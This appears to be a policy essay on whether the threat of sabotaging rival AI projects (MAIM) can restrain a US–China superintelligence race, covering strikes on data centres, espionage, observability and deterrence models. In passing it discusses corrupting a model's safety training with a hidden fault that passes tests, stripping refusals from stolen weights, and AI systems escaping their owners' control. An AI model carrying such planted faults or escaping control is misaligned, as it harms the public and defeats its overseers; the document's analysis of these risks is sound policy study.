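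Cloud companies divide each region into "availability zones", groups of data centres kept apart so that a fault in one zone leaves the others running. Iranian drone strikes knocked out two of the three zones in Amazon's Emirates region (Tom's Hardware, *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*). Banking and payment services were among those that failed (Kahn, 2026, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). The zones are a precaution against fires and power cuts, but an enemy with several drones can hit more than one on the same day.

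Repairs have been slow. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that Amazon warned at once that it expected recovery "to be prolonged". On 30 April, two months after the first strikes, the company still expected the work to take several months and had suspended billing in the region, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026). The continuing war may be part of the reason. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* says Iran hit the sites several times.

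A few cheap drones can therefore put a data centre out of use for longer than many training runs last. This supports the argument by Hendrycks and his co-authors more than the nuclear cases do. But these were commercial cloud sites, and Amazon has many others around the world, so customers with copies of their data elsewhere could switch to another site. A developer whose only sufficiently large site burned down would be in a much worse position. Iran later threatened a site of that kind, a $30 billion Stargate data centre in the Emirates, but Help Net Security reports that it did not carry out the strike.

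### Can an attacker prevent recovery?

MIRI argues that sabotage delays AI projects and raises their costs but cannot guarantee that they fail. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference long before training ended and could go back to the last good version. Destroying hardware from a distance is even harder, because the chips may be of different makes and belong to different organisations, and an operator who sees some of them failing can switch off the power to the rest.

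MIRI has a reason to want sabotage to work, which makes its scepticism more interesting. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that countries should agree to halt frontier development and be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the agreement, so pacifism does not explain MIRI's doubts.

It also draws on tabletop exercises, in which players take the parts of governments and companies. In two, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, but both sides continued at a slower pace. The author had yet to see a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development, but admits that the sample is limited. The result also depends on how much damage the organisers allow an attack to do, which is the question in dispute. The games are therefore better evidence that players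 who suffer sabotage choose to continue than that sabotage cannot stop a project.

The other side's best evidence concerns hardware. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier projects depend on billions of dollars' worth of equipment, and that the supply chains for the best chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. Data centres are also hard to put underground because they are large and give off so much heat. If a developer rebuilds above ground, the attacker can strike again. This answers part of MIRI's case, because a developer can do little with a checkpoint if it has no chips to run it on.

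Sabotage works best when the attacker both destroys a developer's chips and blocks their replacement. A developer that keeps its chips can train for a while without new deliveries, and one that loses them can buy more if its supply is intact. Doing both to a major power would look more like a blockade with bombing than covert sabotage. Cutting off the supply of chips might also harm every other developer that relied on the same factories, including the attacker's own developers. Merely refusing to sell chips is an export control rather than an offensive act.

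Whether sabotage can stop a project also depends on how many sites an attacker would have to hit. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND political scientist Mazarr doubts that either the United States or China could strike hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He wants both countries to make such attacks even harder by dispersing, concealing and protecting their sites and adding spare capacity. An attacker would have to hit on the order of hundreds of sites to cripple a country's whole AI industry, but interrupting one frontier training run might require disabling only the few sites big enough to host it.

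That short list would probably grow, though. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) observe that algorithms and chips keep improving even while the largest projects are stalled. If, for illustration, these improvements halved the number of chips needed for a given model every year, a model that needs 400,000 chips today would need 50,000 in three years, and many sites that are now too small would be large enough. Better methods of training across several locations would add more sites. *Against racing to AGI* concludes that sabotage could delay the most advanced systems but is unlikely to halt progress permanently.

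They also have doubts about the near term. Even in wars between states with advanced cyber forces, few cyberattacks have severely damaged a chosen target. Frontier developers may also use AI to find and fix their own security flaws. Hendrycks and Khoja wrote in September 2025 that security at most AI companies was "remarkably lax", but a company with lax security then could fix its flaws this way within a year or two. If defences improve, the cheap and quiet methods will stop working first.

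On this evidence, one successful cyberattack would most likely delay a well-prepared developer by days or weeks, and an attack that destroyed a large site would most likely delay it by months. To stop the project for longer, the attacker would have to keep attacking for as long as it wanted the project stopped. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest using the extra months to develop better ways of controlling AI. Whether the prospect of such a delay would deter a determined government is a separate question.

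### A damaged model in use

A sabotaged project may recover, but covert sabotage could also backfire when it works, because the developer might deploy the damaged model. If hidden interference leaves the finished model merely "lackluster", as Hendrycks and colleagues put it, a developer that suspects nothing has still spent a great deal of money on it and has good reason to use it.

The effect of sabotage depends largely on the kind of fault it causes. If the model is simply worse at mathematics or programming, ordinary tests will show it, and the project will mainly lose money. A narrower fault could be more dangerous. The model might do well in tests but fail in rare situations that the tests left out. Or the corruption might spoil the later training that teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, while leaving its other abilities intact. The saboteur might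 not know which of these had happened, since it would have little chance to test the finished model. A government trying to restrain a reckless project could therefore make that project's model less safe.

Neither *Superintelligence Strategy* nor MIRI's essay tests this possibility. MIRI's point that developers watch performance closely is a good reason to expect them to catch large faults, but a much weaker reason to expect them to catch narrow ones. The data-contamination research that Help Net Security describes makes a planted fault plausible, but it doesn't show that the developer would miss it.

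Fast16 is the nearest historical parallel. Albright told Zero Day that he highly doubts the false calculations ever reached real devices. He thinks the engineers would have seen bad results, tried to correct them and become stuck. That is reassuring only if Fast16 made sound designs look like failures. Symantec leaves open the possibility that the simulations instead showed false successes, and engineers who believed them might have built a faulty device.

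A covertly damaged AI model would be closer to that second case, because its developer would think the training had worked. If the government behind the sabotage learned that the model was about to run a power grid or a weapon, it could warn the developer. To be believed, it would probably have to admit the sabotage and show the developer where to look for the damage.

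## Can intelligence agencies tell a reckless project from an ordinary one?

A government that wanted to sabotage only reckless AI projects would first have to identify them. Recklessness is harder to observe than size or skill. Two developers may own the same chips and train equally capable models, yet one tests each new model before its staff rely on it, while the other lets AI systems design their successors with hardly anyone checking. A foreign agency could not tell the two apart if it could count their chips but not see how carefully they check their models.

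### Spying as reassurance

Intelligence collection can make a race safer even if no sabotage follows, because states often fear a rival more than the facts justify. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, American intelligence thought it might have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962, and John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in his presidential campaign. Reconnaissance satellites then began to photograph Soviet territory, and in September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate of the Soviet force to 10 to 25 launchers, from 50 to 100 in June. The United States was ahead. By then it had already begun a large missile programme of its own, and Kennedy continued it.

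Better intelligence might reduce some fears about AI in the same way. CNAS judges that, unlike in Silicon Valley, AGI is not the guiding aim of China's AI community and might never be. If spies could confirm this, American officials would have less reason to accept shortcuts on safety for speed. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The committee is complaining, but its claim is also mildly reassuring, since a developer that advances by copying is more likely to follow the leader than to overtake it.

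*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper that draws on interviews with national security leaders, makes the general point that a state is less likely to attack first if it believes it has time to respond. A state with poor awareness can attack too early or, just as badly, become complacent. The paper adds that good intelligence is also dangerous, because a government that knows a rival's weak points may become too confident of winning.

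Spies can also give early warning. If an agency learned that a developer had stopped reviewing its AI systems' work, it could raise the matter with that developer's government, although doing so might expose the source.

### When the spy takes the weights

An agency with enough access to judge a project's safety can often copy what it finds. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, gave the Soviet Union a description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed that design. Soviet engineers still had to build reactors and produce the plutonium, whereas someone who steals model weights needs only enough chips to run them.

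Theft creates a second project at the frontier. The thief can retrain the model to remove its refusals, and may know less about its faults than the original developer does. The stolen methods also give the thief's researchers a better starting point for their next model.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, written at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, Delaney observes that a lagging state that can keep stealing model weights may never fall far behind. In that case, nobody gains a decisive lead, and the lagging state has no need to attack. He notes that a shortage of chips could still hold it back. If he is right, theft might lower the risk of war while increasing the number of places where a dangerous model could escape control.

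A government could order its spies to report on a rival project's safety without stealing its model weights, but the rival would have little reason to believe the spying was that limited. CNAS recommends tracking progress towards AGI and preparing to steal the technology, so a Chinese developer that caught an American spy would reasonably suspect theft. American developers have the same suspicion of China. Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that US agencies had not kept pace with Chinese efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).

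### What is visible from outside

The physical parts of a project are the easiest to see from abroad, and they say the least about recklessness.

| What an agency observes | Where the evidence comes from | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings and cooling | Satellite images, building permits | What the computers are doing |
| Power | Grid connections, heat, supply contracts | Whether the site trains models or serves customers |
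| Chips | Sales and customs records, informers | Where smuggled chips went, and how the developer uses the rest |
| Released models | Direct testing | What the unreleased models can do |
| Algorithms | Published papers, espionage | Recent advances that the developer keeps secret |
| Internal use of AI | Insiders, intercepted messages | How much of the research people still control |
| Safety practice | Published policies, insiders | Whether staff follow the policies under pressure |

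Human researchers have provided useful clues about secret projects. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. Pruet and colleagues think AI may weaken such clues. Science has needed many people and large investments, which gave outsiders some idea of what was going on, but an AI system might make a discovery inside a small data centre, where an adversary could see almost nothing.

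Testers can misjudge even a released model. Pruet and colleagues point out that models can solve some problems only if they spend enough computing power reasoning, so a test that allows little computing power may understate what a model can do. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that the behaviour and security of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss.

### The observability problem

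In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that these gaps could undermine MAIM. He writes that each state has to notice when a rival's project becomes threatening, and that both the United States and China are likely to make mistakes. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, conclude that it was surging ahead, and order sabotage. They might also miss a powerful new model design and do nothing until China had superintelligence.

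Arnold attributes part of the difficulty to states mostly watching chips, computing power and data centres, when a developer can also advance through better algorithms, new model designs or more efficient learning from data. He cites R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 after using far less infrastructure than its American rivals. Senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. R1 shows that a follower can be closer to the leaders than its chips suggest. It is weaker evidence that a developer with few chips could leap far ahead unnoticed, since R1 roughly matched a model that OpenAI had announced months earlier.

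Rapid progress makes the problem worse. If a breakthrough came within days, a state might have to choose between waiting for better evidence and attacking without it. Arnold expects fear of permanent domination to count heavily in favour of attacking.

There are also many places to watch. Arnold counts at least a dozen American developers of frontier models, some with several sites, and others in Europe. He thinks China has the easier task, because Western companies guard their secrets poorly while Chinese companies work closely with a state that can watch its own citizens freely. Americans do benefit from the many models that Chinese companies publish. The number of sites matters more for watching research, which produces the ideas Arnold worries about, than for watching the largest training runs, which still need a few very big data centres.

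Finally, a state that expects sabotage has good reason to hide its progress and spread false reports that it is behind. Its counterspies may also catch the people sent to find out the truth, which can cause a crisis. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down a U-2, one of the American spy planes that had been looking for its missiles, and a summit in Paris collapsed.

Arnold does not reject MAIM, but he wants states to track a wider range of indicators, including talent and energy, and to agree on clear thresholds for action. More indicators would reduce surprises like R1, but most of those he lists measure how advanced a project is, and a careful project can be as advanced as a reckless one.

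Hendrycks and Khoja respond to Arnold the same way they respond to fears of war. They blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. But a government that follows their advice and builds better means of sabotage will find it easier to act on a mistaken report.

### The aluminium tubes

Iraq in 2003 shows how such a mistake can happen. Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which the CIA believed were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Specialists at the US Department of Energy thought the tubes were better suited to ordinary artillery rockets. The US intelligence agencies' joint estimate of October 2002 still treated the tubes as evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, and said it had chemical and biological weapons. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. Their inspectors then found no stockpiles of these weapons and no evidence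 that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme after 1991.

Chips are more ambiguous than the tubes were, since the same processors can serve customers, run ordinary experiments or carry out an intelligence recursion. The agencies had made the opposite mistake before the Gulf War of 1991, when they missed much of the covert programme that Iraq had begun after the raid on Osirak. That failure left analysts readier to assume the worst in 2002. The Bush administration also had its own reasons for wanting war, so better analysis might not have prevented it. A government that already wanted to stop a foreign AI company might be no more careful with its evidence.

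### When does a recursion begin?

Hendrycks and Khoja avoid some of these difficulties by making the intelligence recursion their main red line. Only fully autonomous AI research would cross it, not research in which AI assists people. In a post that MIRI quotes, Hendrycks expects that outsiders could detect a recursion.

The line between a reckless project and an ordinary one is clear at the extremes, but developers are moving towards it gradually. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic wrote that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher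 a few days, while people still set the priorities. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Neither company has crossed the line as Hendrycks and Khoja define it, but it is hard to say what would count as crossing it. If Claude led 95% of the work and people approved each day's results from a summary, a lawyer could still call the research supervised. MIRI compares this with "salami slicing", in which an aggressor advances in steps too small to justify a response. Delaney thinks a state could do the same by gradually enlarging its data centres and training runs.

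A foreign agency would know even less. Anthropic and OpenAI chose to publish their accounts, but a secret project would not publish one. IFP, a policy think tank, recommends that frontier companies publicly share information about trends and risks in automated AI research, which would help outsiders follow the companies that complied.

Once a recursion had clearly begun, there might be little time left to act. MIRI thinks it could move too fast for a rival to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years before superintelligence, which they consider plenty. But if AI research ran at ten times its normal speed, it would make two and a half years' worth of progress during three months of gathering evidence and debating what to do.

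MIRI would therefore draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centres, which agencies could observe far more reliably. MIRI accepts that this line would also forbid a great deal of ordinary AI development. Thresholds that are easier to observe from outside are worse at distinguishing reckless projects from ordinary ones.

### Threats and transparency

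*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes using the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. MIRI objects that this is circular, because a state would threaten to respond when a rival crossed a red line but could not see the crossing without the inspections that the threat was supposed to produce. MIRI suggests that a state might avoid this problem by threatening other targets, such as harmless AI projects or property unrelated to AI, but admits that governments would have reason to resist this kind of blackmail.

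The problem is probably not completely circular, because satellites and spies already reveal something, and a state could make its first threats about activities it can see, such as the construction of an enormous data centre. Hendrycks and Khoja's "organic pathway" to verification would begin this way. But states would then make their first threats when their information was worst, and a false accusation could make the rival less willing to let anyone in.

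### Can a vague line deter?

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, yet no cyberattack has taken down the US power grid. Laws also use imprecise words like "reasonable". Delaney adds that nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet or drone would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it expected no response.

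These examples show that a threat can work without a sharp boundary. The grid case is less convincing, though, because the Volt Typhoon hackers spent years inside American utilities preparing, according to US agencies, for such an attack. Whatever has prevented that attack did not stop them from preparing for it. Automating research is more like the preparation, since a developer does it gradually and profits at every stage.

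The examples also involve events that the defender can observe. A NATO government sees the drone on its radar and then decides what to do. With AI research, ambiguity about the response adds to uncertainty about what the rival is doing. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that governments would keep talking and that early, mild sabotage would show where the limits were. That could restrain a developer that knew it was close to a recursion, but one doing ordinary research might not know what to change.

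### Why most alarms could be false

Even a good assessment can produce mostly false alarms if reckless projects are rare. Suppose that 10 of 200 AI projects are reckless, and that an agency flags 90% of the reckless projects and 10% of the others. It would flag 9 reckless projects and 19 ordinary ones, so about two in three flagged projects would be false alarms. It would also miss one reckless project.

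The result depends heavily on how common recklessness is. If half of the 200 projects were reckless, the same agency would flag 90 of them and only 10 ordinary ones, so 90% of its alarms would be correct. Someone who thinks competition makes nearly every frontier developer reckless can accept this arithmetic and still trust the alarms, but the agency's assessment then adds little to what that person already believed.

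There are far fewer than 200 frontier projects, but agencies would assess the same ones repeatedly. If an ordinary project had a 10% chance of being wrongly flagged as reckless each month, independently of other months, it would have a 72% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once in a year. In practice the errors would not be independent, because an agency that misread a project in March would probably misread it again in April.

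A second check helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. Another assessment with the same accuracy would narrow the 28 flagged projects to about 8 reckless ones and 2 ordinary ones. But two analysts who rely on the same satellite images, or who both believe that a new data centre must be for a recursion, may make the same mistake. How many false alarms a government should accept also depends on what it does next. A private question to Beijing would do little harm if the suspicion is wrong, whereas a missile strike could start a war.

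### What governments are trying to find out

The United States has made foreign AI projects an official intelligence target. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) recommends that several agencies monitor foreign frontier projects that may affect national security, as IAPS noted. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, examines both American and foreign models and leads evaluations of adversaries' systems, according to the House Science Committee (2026).

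In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 47 to 0 for a bill to commission a report on China's AI capabilities (Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026)). A draft spending bill that House appropriators released in April addresses recursion more directly. It would require the State Department to report on China's progress towards "autonomous research capability" and towards AI that improves itself without human intervention, according to the South China Morning Post's *US draft bill targets Beijing’s AI rise*. The department would have 180 days and would use independent, publicly available benchmarks. These can measure released models, but a recursion would most likely start with unreleased ones.

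The draft also calls for a comparison of how the two countries approach AI safety, and for money to develop ways of verifying possible international agreements, according to the Taiwanese news report by 陳, *首次！美眾議院將立法要求全面性評估陸AI發展 欲摸底誰是中國AI老大*. The House passed the spending bill 217 to 209 in July and sent it to the Senate (Legis1), which may change the draft's requirements. The safety comparison comes closest to assessing whether Chinese projects are reckless, although a country's general approach may reveal little about what one company does under pressure.

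In October 2026 President Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and the government's role (Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*). Clayton oversees the agencies that would have to judge foreign projects, so he is well placed to ask them for evidence about safety as well as capability. But Trump also wants the force to keep the United States in the lead, and Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high".

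## Does the threat of sabotage restrain a race or speed it up?

A government that expects sabotage to ruin its bid for superintelligence may decide not to make one. It may also conclude that anything its rivals are ready to attack must be worth having, and hurry to finish before they can act. Deterrence theory does not settle which reaction is likelier, but it helps to identify what a threat needs if it is to restrain anyone. In MIRI's essay on MAIM, David Abecassis uses the theory to draw up seven conditions:

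1. The rival cannot do the forbidden thing without crossing the red line.
2. The threatening state can see the rival cross it.
3. The threatening state can explain clearly where the line is.
4. The rival believes that the state is able to carry out its threat.
5. The rival believes that the state is willing to do so.
6. The threatened harm outweighs what the rival could gain.
7. The rival's leaders respond to costs and benefits.

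His example is American efforts to deter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Any invasion would cross the line, and the fleet would be hard to miss. Washington leaves its response vague, but Chinese leaders know that it could bring both American military intervention and heavy economic losses. AI development has no event as distinct as an invasion.

### Red lines and resolve

Even with perfect intelligence on rival projects, MAIM would have trouble meeting the first condition. Hendrycks and his co-authors want to deter an intelligence recursion and leave ordinary AI progress alone. But a model that is better at programming will probably be better at AI research too, whether or not its developer intended it. MIRI adds that developers cannot reliably predict how well their next model will do a given task, and that they can extend its abilities after training. A company could therefore come very close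 to a recursion without anyone in its government deciding to attempt one.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that if a recursion turns out to be too close to superintelligence, states could use inspections to agree on earlier red lines with wider safety margins. That would help, but it moves their proposal towards MIRI's earlier line and would hinder harmless work in the same way.

The fourth condition depends on what the rival believes. Past sabotage has mostly caused delay, but a government that overestimated its enemy's hackers might hold back anyway, though only until someone tested the threat.

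A state may find it harder to show that it is willing to sabotage a rival's AI project than to show that it is able to. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a state can deter sabotage by threatening to retaliate. They note that the Trump administration's 2018 nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders considering sabotaging an American AI project would have to weigh the risk of nuclear war against the risk of American domination, and they might well choose to accept the risk of domination.

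Hendrycks and Khoja credit this same American threat with protecting the power grid. If they are right, it might also protect American data centres, making Chinese threats against them less credible. They could reply that stopping a training run harms far fewer people than a blackout does, so a nuclear response to it would be much less believable. That reply is plausible for quiet sabotage but less so for missiles.

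Wildeford and Delaney also observe that governments now regard AI training as legitimate and missile attacks on data centres as outrageous. For MAIM to work, that attitude would have to change. Hendrycks and Khoja expect it to, and say that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. But attitudes to nuclear war changed after people saw what the bomb did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. A comparable demonstration of superintelligence might come only after somebody had built it, which would be too late for MAIM.

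### How far does the nuclear comparison go?

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work and argue that most of them are absent or doubtful in AI sabotage. Some of their points build on a RAND commentary by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr. Hendrycks and Khoja find most such comparisons unhelpful, because nuclear deterrence is a threat to retaliate after an attack, while MAIM is a threat to stop a project before it succeeds. The last column of the table gives an assessment of how far that reply helps.

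| What supports nuclear deterrence | The AI case, according to Wildeford and Delaney | Does the reply meet the objection? |
|---|---|---|
| A launch is an unmistakable red line | Progress is gradual | No, since the saboteur must still decide when to act |
| The victim can see missiles coming | A project may be hidden, or visible but hard to judge | No |
| The victim knows who attacked | Attackers could imitate another state | Yes, since a stopped project is a loss whoever stopped it |
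| Enough weapons survive to strike back | Nobody knows what would survive an AI-enabled attack | Mostly, since the saboteur acts first |
| Retaliation almost certainly gets through | Sabotage may fail, and the developer may rebuild | No |
| The weapons do nothing until someone launches them | An AI system might escape its owners' control | No, though this is also a reason to want the project stopped |
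| Both sides understand the situation | Few governments think in these terms yet | No |

The reply answers two objections, but acting first creates another problem. Unlike a state retaliating for a nuclear strike, a saboteur starts the fight in peacetime, against an opponent whose forces are intact. Between nuclear powers, the saboteur therefore still has to fear retaliation. Secrecy would reduce that fear but make the threat harder to communicate.

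They argue more fairly that MAIM would need to last only some years, until states had a more verifiable arrangement, whereas nuclear deterrence has had to last for generations. They also note that nuclear deterrence has survived strains on its own assumptions.

Rehman and his co-authors also worry that poor intelligence could lead a state to attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja blame the race itself and reply that their proposals would turn an unplanned scramble to strike first into something more orderly. Their reply is more convincing as a case for talks and inspections than for a larger stock of cyberweapons.

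### When racing still pays

Invented figures can illustrate the sixth condition, that the harm must outweigh the gain. A state values superintelligence at 100 and would have to spend 10 on the project. It expects a 10% chance of losing control, which would mean a loss of 100. Without sabotage, the expected value is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80, or 70 after subtracting the 10 spent on the project.

Suppose that a rival can end the project with probability q, before it produces either a prize or a catastrophe. The expected value of racing is then:

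(1 − q) × 80 − 10

This reaches zero when q is 0.875, so racing is worthwhile as long as sabotage has less than an 87.5% chance of success. That chance would be hard to achieve in an operation that planners can hardly rehearse on the real target.

The standard is even harder to meet if sabotage only delays the project. The next table shows the expected value of racing under three assumptions about the effect of successful sabotage.

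| Effect of successful sabotage | Expected value if it succeeds half the time | Expected value if it always succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Ends the project for good | 30 | −10 |
| Causes a delay that halves the value of the outcome | 50 | 30 |
| Forces the state to spend another 10 on rebuilding | 65 | 60 |

When sabotage causes delay or rebuilding, racing is still worthwhile even if every attack succeeds. A guaranteed delay would deter this state only if it destroyed at least seven-eighths of the outcome's value. If the delay destroyed half the value, the rival would have to threaten additional harm worth at least 30, for instance by attacking something unrelated to AI. MIRI expects MAIM to drift from denial towards punishment in this way. It considers this more dangerous because states are usually provoked more by being punished for an attempt than by having it blocked.

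The calculation also assumes that a state loses nothing by staying out of the race. If it expects to lose 50 whenever it fails to get superintelligence first, the break-even probability rises from 87.5% to about 92%. Mutual deterrence is supposed to remove the fear of falling behind, because the rival cannot race either. So a state's threat should work best when the state can convince its target that it will not race. An American plan to stop China while American companies carried on would not give China that assurance.

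Hendrycks and Khoja have a better reply than the 87.5% figure suggests, because they also want to steer states towards less dangerous methods. Suppose the state could use a slower method that avoids a recursion and that its rivals would tolerate, at the same cost of 10 and with an outcome worth 60. It would prefer the slower method once the chance of fatal sabotage to the recursion passed 25%. If sabotage only halved the recursion's value, the threshold would be 50%. The threat can therefore change how a state pursues advanced AI even when the threat is far too weak to make the state give up.

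This is probably the most promising use of the threat, but it requires more of intelligence agencies than a threat against all large projects would. The rival must be able to tell the slower method from a recursion, and must leave the slower method alone. If the rival attacked both, the state would gain nothing by choosing the slower, safer method.

The seventh condition matters because real leaders may not maximise expected value. MIRI accepts that a cautious government might hold back if it thought sabotage very likely to ruin a huge investment, even if racing had the higher expected value, and that this helps the case for MAIM. But fear could also lead a government to let private companies race, if it believed any interference would lose the contest, and neither Washington nor Beijing seems content to be second.

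### Why a greater danger may not slow the race

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a race can remove the added caution people often expect from states as the possible catastrophe grows. In his model, "preemption" means deploying AGI before the rival does, and neither side attacks the other.

Two states compete for a prize worth V. The leader pays an investment cost, I, to deploy its AGI, which is safe with probability π. If it is safe, the other state, the follower, gets a share S of the prize. If it is unsafe, each state suffers a loss of D. The expected payoffs are:

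Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

Both lines contain the same expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, because waiting does not protect the follower from the leader's unsafe AGI. When a state compares leading with following, that loss cancels out. Leading becomes the better choice once the prize exceeds this threshold:

V* = I ÷ ((1 − 2S)π)

The threshold is about 11 if the investment cost and chance of safety stay at 10 and 90%, as in the earlier illustration, and the follower gets no prize. Raising the loss from catastrophe from 100 to 1,000 doesn't change the threshold, but it lowers the leader's expected payoff to −20 at a prize of 100. The state still deploys because following would give it −100. Tan calls the range in which this happens the "suicide region", and it widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

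In his version of a nuclear standoff, a state that does not attack survives. The damage from war then lowers only the attacker's payoff, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

Tan's result depends on the follower's belief that the leader will deploy. If neither state deployed, each would get zero in the example, which is better than −20. An earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon for RAND covers the choice before the race begins. According to Tan's summary, both states can stably choose caution when the expected harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of going first. Warnings about loss of control may therefore do more good before governments believe a race is under way.

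Tan's model does not include sabotage, but it can be added. Suppose that whichever state tries to deploy first has a chance q of being stopped for good, and that nobody then takes its place. If the follower gets nothing, the threshold becomes I ÷ ((1 − q)π). A 50% chance of sabotage doubles it from about 11 to 22. A prize of 100 falls below the threshold only once q passes 89%, so the threat restrains the race here, but it has to be about as reliable as in the earlier example, where the figure was 87.5%.

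Tan gets the same doubling, to about 22, if the follower receives a quarter of the prize. Equal shares remove the pressure to deploy first. Sharing also has the advantage that nobody has to break into anything, though a state that expects to dominate the world may not keep its promise to share.

In the model, concern about safety can also push a state to deploy first. If a state believes its own AGI is more likely to be safe than its rival's, the danger no longer cancels out and becomes a reason to go first. With a possible loss of 1,000, a ten-percentage-point difference in the chance of safety adds 100 to the expected benefit of deploying early. A state that considered its rival reckless might use sabotage instead of rushing, but it could just as easily use sabotage to gain time for its own hasty deployment.

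*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) presents a second RAND model, in which states can choose sabotage. It begins with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly, but both would be better off if both cooperated. Mutual cooperation between the United States and China produces the most economic growth, yet both choose sabotage. Adding destabilising new weapons, repeated rounds or the possibility of a preemptive strike makes the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds accumulating risks such as misuse and misalignment.

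In Root's model, states end up sabotaging each other, which is a bad outcome, whereas under MAIM, the threat of sabotage is meant to get them to cooperate. The two views are compatible if states can move from sabotage to an agreement. But neither Root nor Tan tests how real governments value the outcomes, and the conclusions of such simple models depend largely on the values the modeller assigns to them.

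### When would a state go to war over AGI?

Burdette and Demelash draw on the study of preventive war to set out variables that shape the pressure to attack, then apply them to three scenarios for AGI. They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state would be more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

Research on preventive war helps explain this. In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon showed that a declining state may fight even when both sides would prefer a bargain, because the rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength to demand more. The declining state is more tempted to attack if it expects to lose a lot of power, is fairly sure of this, and believes an attack would work without too much harm to itself.

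Before anyone has AGI, most of these judgements are guesses. A state that has AGI knows much better what it could lose, and may think its AGI protects it from retaliation. This could explain Burdette and Demelash's finding, but they have not shown that it does.

If they are right that states are unlikely to attack to prevent a monopoly, critics of MAIM may be exaggerating the danger of war, but rivals also have less reason to believe threats to escalate to the most severe attacks. Their conclusion applies less to covert sabotage, which states might attempt because they expect it to stay below the level of war.

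Clark (2025), an Anthropic co-founder, discusses a later version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, in his newsletter *Import AI*. He concludes that leaders who understand how powerful AI could become may be more likely to go to war over it. He thinks most people would still say that policymakers should be informed, but he isn't fully convinced by that answer. The problem is especially serious for MAIM, which works only if governments believe that a rival's superintelligence would let the rival dominate them, because that belief is also their main reason to build superintelligence first.

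RAND's Infinite Potential exercises offer a little evidence about how people react to that belief. In each session, policymakers, researchers and people from industry spend two hours responding to a simulated crisis involving AGI. RAND's Rich Girven reports 52 sessions, each using one of nine scenarios, and more than 1,400 player-hours, which works out to about 13 players a session.

In one scenario, Two Moonshots, participants who believed in a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive American response. According to RAND, this would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Advice also depended on how participants defined AGI, because that affected how much time they thought they had. The exercise supports the worry that belief in a decisive lead encourages haste, though players in a two-hour game may be bolder than real officials.

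In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments may disagree about who is ahead. A state might also enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems. Even a groundless fear of a first strike could make leaders quick to attack in a crisis. By this reasoning, secret preparations for sabotage add to the danger, because they give one side an advantage that the other can't take into account.

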